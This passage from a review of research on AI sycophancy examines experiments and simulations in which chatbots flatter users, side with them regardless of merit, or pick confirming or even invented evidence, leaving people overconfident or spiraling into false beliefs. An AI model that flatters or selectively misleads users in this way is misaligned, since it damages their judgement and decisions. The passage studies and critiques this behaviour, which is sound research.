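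In the second experiment, agreeable advice had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Cheng and colleagues infer that a reputation for neutrality makes flattery more harmful. But they did not randomly assign people to see the adviser as objective. Someone who is persuaded by advice has a reason to call it objective afterwards, which could also explain the result.

Noticing that a chatbot is too agreeable may not help users much anyway. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dispute with the same kind of agreeable chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot (by 0.18 standard deviations for moral trust) and their intention to use it again (by 0.15).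 It had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, though the study could not rule out a small reduction in how right they felt. A provider that added such a label might therefore lose some goodwill without protecting its users.

### From approval to commercial incentive

Cheng and colleagues argue from these ratings that market forces are unlikely to curb sycophancy. Users trust agreeable models more and are more willing to return to them. Developers train models to satisfy users in the moment, which pushes the models towards appeasement. Since appeasement also encourages adoption and engagement, developers have little reason to curb it. The researchers suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

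The claim about training has the most support. People rated agreeable advice 9% to 15% higher, and such ratings can shape the next model even if no users return. But each participant rated only one kind of advice, whereas preference models learn from comparisons of two replies. Someone who saw both kinds might find the critical advice more useful, or might like it even less.

The claim about engagement depends on a single question, which asked how likely participants were to use the model again for similar questions. The title's "promotes dependence" is too strong, because nobody observed whether participants came back, and people are often poor at predicting their own habits. The gap was also modest. A rise of 0.61 points, or 13%, implies averages of about 4.7 out of 7 after critical advice and 5.3 after agreeable advice. Even after eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to find them in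 the wrong, participants were on average more inclined than not to use it again.

Even if fewer of them came back, this would not show that they had switched to a rival, because the experiment did not offer one. Like the man with the dog-food plan, they could stop raising one subject and keep using the assistant for everything else. If they pay a fixed monthly fee, the provider might even save money by handling fewer conversations. A company has a stronger commercial incentive to make its assistant agreeable if people choose an assistant for personal advice and then use it for everything else, or if the company earns money from the time they spend with it.

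Cheng and colleagues looked for differences by age, gender, personality and experience with AI, and found none that reliably changed the effect on users' intention to return. That mildly eases the concern that a candid assistant would mostly lose the users who are easiest to flatter, although a study of 800 people could easily miss such differences.

The experiments give companies reason to expect complaints and lower ratings if they make an assistant more critical. They do not show that users would switch to a rival, and the case for leaving nothing to the market depends heavily on users doing so.

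### What the chatbots were compared with

The main objection to the experiments is that everyone received either agreeable or critical advice, so the results cannot show how AI advice affects people compared with deciding without it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this point in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their own experiment included a group with no chatbot.

In the live chat, for example, people rated how right they felt at an average of about 5.2 out of 7 after agreeable advice and 4.2 after critical advice. If people who talked to no one would have averaged 5.2, the agreeable chatbot changed nothing, and the whole difference came from the critical one making people doubt themselves. If they would have averaged 4.2, the whole difference came from the agreeable chatbot. The results are consistent with both possibilities and anything in between. The first is plausible because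 many people enter a quarrel already convinced that they are right.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, explaining that people often read "neutral" replies as quietly taking their side, which would have made the comparison hard to interpret. This is a fair reason, but it doesn't explain why every group used a chatbot. They also report that the agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. If so, the experiment gives a rough idea of what would happen if an ordinary assistant of that period became critical, but it can't show whether people would have been better off without AI.

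However, the chatbots only partly resembled ordinary assistants, because both had instructions not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it. A commercial assistant might side with a user but still offer to draft an apology, which could undo some of the harm.

The critical chatbot's verdict was fixed before users described their disputes, so it was also not candid in the sense used here. This matters less in the imagined disputes, because the forum had blamed the writer and the critical reply agreed with the forum. People who accepted the agreeable reply accepted advice that most outsiders would call wrong, which is close to overreliance. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault. The researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, and some participants presumably owed no apology. If the chatbot talked them into apologizing, the experiment would have counted bad advice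 as a success.

A candid assistant would have sided with some of the 800 participants and against others, so it would probably have put off fewer of them than the critical chatbot did. If it had sided against half of them, and people had reacted to each verdict as they did in the experiment, their average intention to return would have been about 0.3 points lower than with the agreeable chatbot. With the critical chatbot, it was 0.61 points lower.

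## Thirty economic decisions made with and without a chatbot

Unlike the personal-conflict experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows what people decide without a chatbot. The two economists ran it in March 2026 with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decisions, 24 of which involved real money. They found that an ordinary chatbot, although measurably sycophantic, tended to move people away from their first inclination.

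### From a leaning to a choice

Each participant made ten of the 30 decisions. Some, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer. Others, such as how much to put into shares or whether to cooperate with a stranger, depended on taste or conscience. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier project by other economists, so they could not pick ones that favoured a particular result.

In one task, the dictator game, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers doubled whatever a participant sent, but there was a 10% chance that the stranger received nothing. After reading the rules, participants clicked on "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount" to show which way they were leaning. Some participants, chosen at random, then decided straight away. Others first chatted for about three minutes with either a default chatbot or a more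 sycophantic version, which had one extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. A prewritten opening message, which participants could edit, stated their leaning.

*Polarization* here means the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, among people who decide alone, those leaning toward a substantial gift send $2.00 on average and those leaning toward little or nothing send $0.80. The gap is $1.20. If people who chat first send $2.20 and $0.60, the gap has grown to $1.60 and the chatbot has polarized them. If they send $1.90 and $0.90, the gap has shrunk to $1.00 and the chatbot has depolarized them. (These amounts are invented.)

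To combine tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices among people who decided alone. They then estimated

$$\text{choice} = \alpha + \beta_0 U + \beta_1 T U + \beta_2 T(1-U) + \text{error},$$

where $U$ is 1 for people leaning toward the higher choice and 0 for the rest, and $T$ is 1 for people who chatted and 0 for those who did not. The gap without a chatbot is $\beta_0$. The chatbot moves one group by $\beta_1$ and the other by $\beta_2$, so it changes the gap by $\beta_1-\beta_2$.

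### An agreeable chatbot that narrowed the gap

In an average conversation, 62% of the arguments the default chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The table shows how each version changed people's decisions compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
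| Gap in confidence about which direction was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final choice on other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The default chatbot narrowed the gap between the groups' choices by about a fifth, from 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot. Both groups moved toward the middle by similar amounts. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on the gap, so adding flattery removed most of the narrowing but did not push the groups' choices further apart than they were without a chatbot.

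Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10% predicted a narrowing as large as the one that occurred.

Part of the narrowing may be an artifact of three tasks that offered only two options, such as cooperating or not. If nearly everyone who leans toward cooperating would go on to cooperate, almost any change of mind, even a careless one, narrows the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's certainty about which option was right, the overall narrowing fell from 0.22 to 0.14 but remained significant.

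A narrower gap is also not always an improvement, since a chatbot that habitually recommended compromise would narrow it without teaching users anything. In another task, three people each have $3 and can pay into a shared fund, which the researchers multiply by 1.2 and split equally, so a person gets back only 40 cents of each dollar they contribute. One participant leaned toward contributing little. The default chatbot correctly explained that contributing nothing would earn the most, but it also suggested a moderate contribution, and the participant gave $1.61. This counts as depolarization, but whether the decision was better depends on how much the participant cared about the group.

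The accuracy results are better evidence that the chatbot helped. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the default version. The more sycophantic version's improvement was similar before the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and people, but afterward it fell to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann also treat people's greater certainty as a sign that they found the default chatbot informative. This is less convincing, because the more sycophantic version gave people a more one-sided set of arguments yet raised their certainty further on matters of preference. The more sycophantic version also made people more confident that their first leaning had been right. Someone who makes the same choice with more confidence may be harder to dissuade later, and an experiment that ends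 with the choice would not measure that effect.

The researchers think the gap narrowed because even an agreeable chatbot mentions things people have overlooked. One participant was leaning toward many counting jobs at 25 cents each. The default chatbot pointed out that 20 jobs would mean 20 to 40 minutes of repetitive work for $5, and the participant settled on 10. Across the tasks, the balance of arguments predicted the change in the gap better than how strongly the chatbot agreed or how much it flattered. An assistant may therefore be able to protect people's judgement by volunteering counterarguments, even in a friendly tone.

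### Moral decisions and a newer model

The narrowing did not differ significantly between kinds of task, but the evidence is weaker for moral decisions. On those tasks alone, the estimated narrowing was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied one moral decision with a newer model. More than 400 people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. They first chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or no one. The AI affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. The study was too small to rule out a modest fall in generosity.

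The model's advice also depended heavily on the conversation. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. The amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Participants noticed that the AI was more sycophantic than the human advisers but rated it much more trustworthy. An adviser can apparently please people by agreeing with them without changing their behaviour much.

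### Do people want more flattery?

After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how useful and enjoyable it had been. They also asked whether participants wanted to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, and acted on this choice for a random 1% of them.

The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. About 65% of answers favoured keeping the same chatbot, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. The p-value for this difference in share was between 0.05 and 0.10, so the data are compatible with a fall of about three percentage points and with no change. The underlying model had a larger effect. People rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again.

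So people did not prefer more flattery than chatbots already supply. On average, they rated the default's usefulness at about 3.55 and the more sycophantic version's at about 3.49. The experiment does not show whether they wanted less flattery, because it had no chatbot less sycophantic than the default. If people had rated a more candid version 3.4, the default would be close to what they like best, and a company that made its assistant more candid would lose approval. If they had rated it 3.7, companies would be supplying more flattery than people want.

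Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be near the level of validation that users prefer. That would reassure people who fear that assistants will keep getting more flattering, but it would discourage a company that wants to offer a franker one. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found in the personal-conflict experiments that people were less inclined to return to a critical chatbot, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that most people picked the sycophantic style when free to choose.

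It is also unclear what people disliked about the more sycophantic version. It flattered them more but also raised fewer opposing arguments, so they may have wanted those arguments without minding the praise. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports that researchers on a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology make a similar distinction, between shifting a factual answer toward the user's belief and adding flattery to an answer, and are using both in their experiments.

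Asking people whether they would keep the same chatbot comes closer to measuring switching than asking whether they would return, because they chose between two chatbots and had a small chance of getting their choice. However, the chatbots were unnamed and part of one experiment, and nobody had to give up a chat history, pay for a subscription or learn a new app.

### What the other models offered

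To compare its chatbots with others on the market, the study sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 54 models from eight companies. All 54 were sycophantic, meaning they gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the study's default chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic chatbot. Sycophancy rose slightly after 2024, but the rise was not statistically significant. Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the study's more sycophantic chatbot.

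Companies had not built more flattering models, although adding one sentence of instructions was enough to make one. But none of the 54 models was impartial. The messages covered both leanings on every task, so if a model had raised the same points whatever the user thought, about half its arguments overall would have supported the user's leaning and half would have opposed it. Users who wanted such a model could not have found one in this group, so their continued use of sycophantic assistants is weak evidence of whether they would choose a franker one.

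The experiment found no sign that people turn to AI mainly for the decisions it distorts, which could still harm them. When participants could choose which tasks to discuss, they favoured complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and were less interested in moral ones. The gap also narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly (by 0.26 standard deviations) than among those who used it less (0.10).

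### Learning a rule from a chatbot's examples

A default chatbot did much worse in an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). In the experiment, 557 people played a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two.

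The game had three rounds. In each, players saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the first round, the sequences came from a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1 and chose them in different ways for different players:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
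| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default, with no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Random sequences produced five times as many discoveries as the default chatbot. They also made players much less confident, which was usually appropriate because most players still had the wrong rule. A fifth version, instructed to praise players enthusiastically, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, so praise alone does not seem to explain the default chatbot's poor result.

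Suppose a player knows that the numbers are even and no larger than 20, and considers two rules equally likely: any three even numbers, or three even numbers that rise by two. The first rule allows 1,000 sequences and the second allows eight. She guesses that the numbers rise by two, and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under her guess as under the other rule, and she would be right to become 99% sure. But it picked 8-10-12 because of her guess. A random sequence such as 14-4-20 would have shown her that she was wrong.

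Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let $p(h)$ be the player's belief in each possible rule $h$. She draws her guess from these beliefs, and the chatbot draws a sequence $d$ from those that fit the guess. Each sequence then appears with probability $p(d)=\sum_h p(d\mid h)\,p(h)$, which is exactly how often she already expected to see it. Averaged over the sequences she might receive, her updated belief is

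$$\sum_d p(d)\,\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)} = p(h).$$

A large group of such players would learn nothing on average, but each would tend to grow more confident in her first guess. This would happen even if none of them were vain or careless, as long as they mistook examples chosen to fit their guesses for independent evidence.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The default chatbot did only 8.2 percentage points worse than the one that contradicted players, and the evidence for this difference was borderline. More players quit early when they received random sequences, though the discovery rate would still be about 25% if all those who quit had failed. The default chatbot may also have chosen confirming examples because it interpreted a player's guess as a request to check it, and not because its training favoured pleasing people. The effect on the player would be the same, but a developer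 would need a different remedy.

### How a rational user can be misled

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used simulations to study what happens when this process continues for much longer. Their simulated user starts out undecided about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds:

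1. The user voices an opinion, with a probability that matches her current belief.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks at random. A sycophantic reply supports the opinion the user has just voiced, with invented evidence if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

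Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. A user therefore becomes 99% sure of a falsehood once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies misled users significantly more often than an impartial one.

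Banning false statements reduced the problem but did not remove it. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false belief, so the chance that at least one of two does is 64%. When the user voices that belief, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can therefore usually find accurate evidence for it, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She was misled much less often, but chatbots that flattered her in 10% to 50% of their replies still misled her more often than an impartial one did. When they flattered her more often, she tended to notice and discount what they said. A chatbot that selectively presented true facts misled her more than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to notice.

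These simulations show that such a spiral is possible, but not how common it is. The simulated user learns only from the chatbot, which is rarely true of real people. There is some evidence of the same feedback in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs from people with delusional beliefs, many of whom thought their chatbot was sentient. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. But the study sampled only conversations that had already gone wrong, so it cannot show how often conversations do.

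### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably how much people depended on the chatbot for evidence. In the 30 decisions, participants had read the rules, and more than a third of the default chatbot's arguments went against their leaning. In the rule game, every new sequence came from the chatbot, so players had nothing else to test their guess against. The man with the dog-food plan could be in either position. If he pastes his figures into an assistant, it may praise the idea but still mention the courier, which is all he needs. If he asks for examples of pet-food subscriptions that succeeded, they may all be true, but they won't show him that he loses $3 on each box.

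He could not tell these situations apart by how sure he felt afterwards, because the default chatbots made people more certain in both experiments but improved their answers only in the first.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the default chatbot with no chatbot, whereas Batista and Griffiths compared it with unbiased evidence. An ordinary assistant could well be better than no assistant and worse than a candid one. Across the 30 decisions, the gap narrowed by roughly 0.01 standard deviations more for each percentage-point decrease in the share of the chatbot's arguments that favoured the user. If that relationship continued below the range the experiment tested, a chatbot that split its arguments evenly between the two sides would narrow the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the default.

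People also had little reason to defend their leanings in the 30 decisions, because they had only just seen each problem and clicked a button to show which way they leaned. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend, or told their family that they are leaving their job, has more to lose by changing their mind. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identity or self-image is at stake.

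Repetition may matter too, though it cannot explain the rule game's result, since most players finished in about five minutes. The chatbot's effect was no weaker in participants' last five decisions than in their first five, but each decision concerned a new subject. The spiral that Chandra and colleagues describe requires a user to hear the same belief confirmed often enough to keep bringing it up.

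## Three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant

Most of the experiments on flattery described so far lasted a single sitting. Dependence takes longer to develop, and so may a user's irritation with an assistant that keeps objecting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies of 3,075 American adults, run between January and April 2026. In the largest study, people discussed personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks. The researchers preregistered all five studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

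### Three styles from one model

All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style. They differed in how they responded to the user's views.

The researchers instructed the agreeable chatbot to agree with the user and support their views. GPT-4o tends toward flattery even without such instructions, so for the neutral chatbot they added a second step that removed any validating or affirming language from the model's replies. The challenging chatbot had the same basic instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which a fictitious user told it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

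Including a neutral chatbot can separate the appeal of flattery from the dislike of criticism, which the *Science* experiments on personal conflicts could not do. If people like a neutral chatbot no more than a critical one, a company that has already stopped flattering users can add objections without making its chatbot less popular. If they like it as much as an agreeable one, the company can stop flattering users without losing popularity, but will lose some if it adds objections.

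However, the neutral chatbot was not a default assistant. Ordinary GPT-4o would presumably have fallen between neutral and agreeable, so a company that made its default assistant neutral should expect smaller changes than the study found.

The challenging chatbot also differed from a candid one because it looked for flaws whether or not the user's view had serious ones. This probably mattered less in the three-week study than it would in everyday use. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so many of the chatbot's objections were probably fair.

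### Support that people expect from friends

The first three studies examined why an agreeable chatbot might compete with a user's friends. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important different kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths more from a person (by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but valued practical advice about equally from both.

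Another 391 people then used either the agreeable or the neutral chatbot to discuss a problem. In their ratings, the agreeable one scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, both of which people say they look for in friends, but no higher for practical advice.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally consult, then talked to one of the two chatbots. Those who got the agreeable one expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). This could increase overreliance, because friends are another source of disagreement. If a flattering chat convinces the man with the dog-food plan that the matter is settled, he may never mention it to the friend who would have asked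 about the courier. But the study did not measure whether people went on to talk to anyone.

### Twelve conversations about personal problems

For the three-week study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. The group without a chatbot only answered surveys at the beginning and end.

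Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one. By the end, participants with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family.

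This is evidence about dependence, but it concerns what people said they would do. The study fixed the number of conversations, so it could not show whether people would have used an agreeable chatbot more often. The preference appeared early and then persisted, rather than building up gradually over the three weeks.

People with the agreeable chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is small, because if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the agreeable chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

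The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to other people comparing less favorably with the agreeable chatbot. People using the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points among those using the agreeable one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by other people, so the gap was smaller mainly because people felt more understood by the agreeable chatbot. In a statistical analysis, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt, and a disappointing week with friends might have led someone to rate the chatbot more generously.

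Alternatively, the neutral chatbot may have raised people's satisfaction while the agreeable one did not change it. The group without a chatbot could have helped settle this, but it did not take the weekly surveys that tracked satisfaction.

Several feared effects did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the agreeable chatbot for three weeks were no less intellectually humble, did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person, and spent about as much time with others. Emotional well-being did not differ among the three groups.

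The result for social time may reflect the study's design. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising, although 84.4% of participants had mostly used AI for productivity. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally give to AI. If using an assistant displaces time with other people whatever its style, making it more candid would help only if people then used it less.

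### What the challenging chatbot changed

After each conversation, participants rated how it had gone. The table shows how the agreeable chatbot's ratings compared with those of the other two.

| Rating after a conversation | Agreeable compared with neutral | Agreeable compared with challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher | Higher |
| Helpfulness of the conversation | Higher | Higher |
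| Feeling good afterwards | Higher | Higher |
| Intention to act on the advice | Higher | Higher |
| Certainty about one's own view | No significant difference | Higher |

The effect of pushback showed most clearly in how certain people were of their views. They were less certain after talking to the challenging chatbot than after talking to the agreeable one, while simply removing the flattery had no significant effect. On topics the researchers had chosen because the user might be making a mistake, some loss of certainty was probably healthy.

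People were more willing to follow advice from the agreeable chatbot than advice from the other two, which is relevant to overreliance. This is worrying because the researchers found its advice to be more self-focused and less considerate of others. But they did not establish which advice was wrong, so the rate of overreliance cannot be calculated from this study.

It is less clear whether pushback lowers dependence. The article's text compares the agreeable and neutral chatbots on how inclined people were to ask a chatbot instead of friends, but gives no such result for the challenging one. The challenging chatbot probably did less than the agreeable one to draw people away from their friends. People felt less understood by it and found it less helpful, and these two ratings accounted for 59% and 48% of the difference between the agreeable and neutral chatbots (the percentages overlap).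 It is unclear whether the challenging chatbot also did less than the neutral one. If it did not, developers could reduce this kind of dependence by removing flattery, without making an assistant challenge its users.

People also showed no sign of warming to criticism. Feeling understood was the only rating that rose over the three weeks, while the others stayed flat or fell slightly. These results give companies little reason to expect that users will come to appreciate a challenging assistant after a dozen conversations.

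### Who dropped out

Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, so there was no clear sign that pushback drove people away. Across the three styles, 15.7% of participants failed to complete all 12 sessions.

If the three groups were about the same size, the reported test statistic implies that the highest and lowest drop-out rates were roughly four percentage points apart. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 36% of the time. With groups of about 340, the study could easily have missed a real effect of a few points, but a company would notice losing an extra 4% of its users in three weeks.

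Even identical rates would be weak evidence that pushback does not repel users. Participants earned about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus spread over the three weeks for completing every session. Unlike ordinary users, participants who tired of the assistant's objections would have lost money by quitting.

Participants also could not switch to a rival within the study, since each had access to only one of its chatbots. Someone could have finished a session with the challenging chatbot, collected the payment and then taken the same problem to ChatGPT. That person would have counted as staying in the study, although a provider would have lost a conversation to a competitor. The drop-out figures show only that the challenging chatbot was not unpleasant enough to make many more people give up a modest payment to avoid it.

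### A free choice among three styles

In the fifth study, 500 participants each described a personal situation and discussed it for three turns with each of the three chatbots, which appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

The agreeable chatbot was the first choice of 54.6% of participants. The test statistic implies shares of 25.0% and 20.4% for the other two, so between a fifth and a quarter of participants preferred the challenging one. The preference for the agreeable chatbot did not vary significantly with the topic or depend on which chatbot people tried first.

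People who chose the agreeable chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say theirs was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said theirs gave the most objective advice. People seem to have wanted different benefits, and a sizeable minority preferred advice they saw as objective.

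A company with a candid assistant could succeed even though most users prefer an agreeable one. Suppose a market has four equally good agreeable assistants, one neutral one and one challenging one, and people's tastes match those in the study. The four agreeable assistants would split 54.6% of users and get about 14% each, while the challenging one would get at least 20%. But if a company that already served most of the market with an agreeable assistant made it challenging for everyone, and rivals offered the other styles, it would be the first choice of no more than a quarter of users.

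The study covered only personal problems, where feeling understood matters a great deal, whereas real markets include many other uses. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance and 23.9% for writing. In Conlon and Schwardmann's economic tasks, people showed no greater demand for a more sycophantic chatbot. But the preference for agreement extends beyond personal problems. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) found that 1,000 participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and considered them more competent and trustworthy.

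Three turns are also too few for people to learn whether the advice was good. The man with the dog-food plan can tell at once which assistant is more pleasant, but he won't know which was right until he gets his first courier bill. A short trial therefore favours flattery, although many people may choose an assistant after trying it just as briefly.

Preferences can also change with use. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Talking to an AI for five minutes made people more willing to choose an AI in future, even if they had wanted a human. If use also changes which style of assistant people prefer, some users who receive a candid assistant by default may come to prefer it. But the AI in these experiments had instructions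 to be supportive and empathetic, so people may not get used to criticism in the same way.

People in those experiments rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. This suggests that ratings from people who had to use a challenging chatbot may understate its appeal to those who want one.

### Whether a menu of styles would help

The researchers who ran the three-week study argue that letting users adjust an assistant's style, as OpenAI already does with ChatGPT, is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. They point out that most people chose flattery even after trying the alternatives, and that users in real conversations sometimes push an assistant to validate them.

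The effect of offering a menu of styles depends on the default. If all users chose as the participants did, 45% would switch from an agreeable default to a less flattering chatbot, while 55% would switch from a neutral default to the agreeable one. The study did not compare people who had a menu with people who did not, and it required everyone to try all three styles. Many real users may never open the settings, in which case the default would matter more than the menu.

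A company also could not easily protect people by withholding the agreeable style from those most at risk. In the three-week study, the main effects were not significantly stronger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice.

The participants also chose without knowing how the three chatbots worked. Some might have rejected the agreeable one if it had been labelled as taking their side regardless, though labels may not change many minds. When Ibrahim and colleagues put warnings above an agreeable chatbot, people became slightly less inclined to use it again but felt just as understood, validated and cared for. Feeling understood was the main reason people gave for choosing the agreeable style. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, although some proposed laws rely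 on such notices.

Both groups of researchers conclude that developers will need to change the models themselves. This would protect users who never touch the settings, but those who dislike the change could still go to a rival that flatters them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a model could ask users questions that help them think through a situation before it validates their view. Such a model might make people feel understood without taking their side. None of the three chatbots in the choice study had instructions to do this, so the study cannot show how many people would have preferred it to flattery.

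## How the manner of disagreement changes what users think of it

Most people in the choice study preferred the agreeable chatbot, but chatbots that disagree often differ from agreeable ones in other ways too. They praise less, they can be curt, and some give orders. If their manner puts people off, a company can keep its assistant's objections and reword them, but that will not win back everyone if people dislike even polite contradiction.

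### Four versions of one model

Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was the accuracy-first assistant, and another was the default. A mildly sycophantic version had to agree first, raise any concerns gently and move toward the user's view if the user pushed back. A strongly sycophantic version could never tell users they were wrong.

| Version | Right after repeated challenges | Right on ordinary knowledge questions | Sided with both people in a dispute |
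|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 53.0% | 19.4% |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | 62.7% |

For the last column, the researchers gave each version two accounts of the same dispute, one from each side, and counted how often it told both people they were not in the wrong. All four versions answered ordinary knowledge questions about equally well, so the instructions changed whether the model kept to correct answers without changing its underlying knowledge.

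Naveed and Fain then asked 200 people to discuss three policy proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26). It also scored 0.78 points lower for treating people's views with respect. Its averages were still above the midpoint, so people were less enthusiastic about it but not hostile.

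Extra flattery brought no benefit. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default, much as Conlon and Schwardmann had found with economic decisions.

The accuracy-first version seems to have made some people doubt themselves. They became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the default. But confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, so objections can't explain all of the doubt. By contrast, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that agreeable chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain. Since the policy proposals had no correct answer, neither result shows whose confidence was justified.

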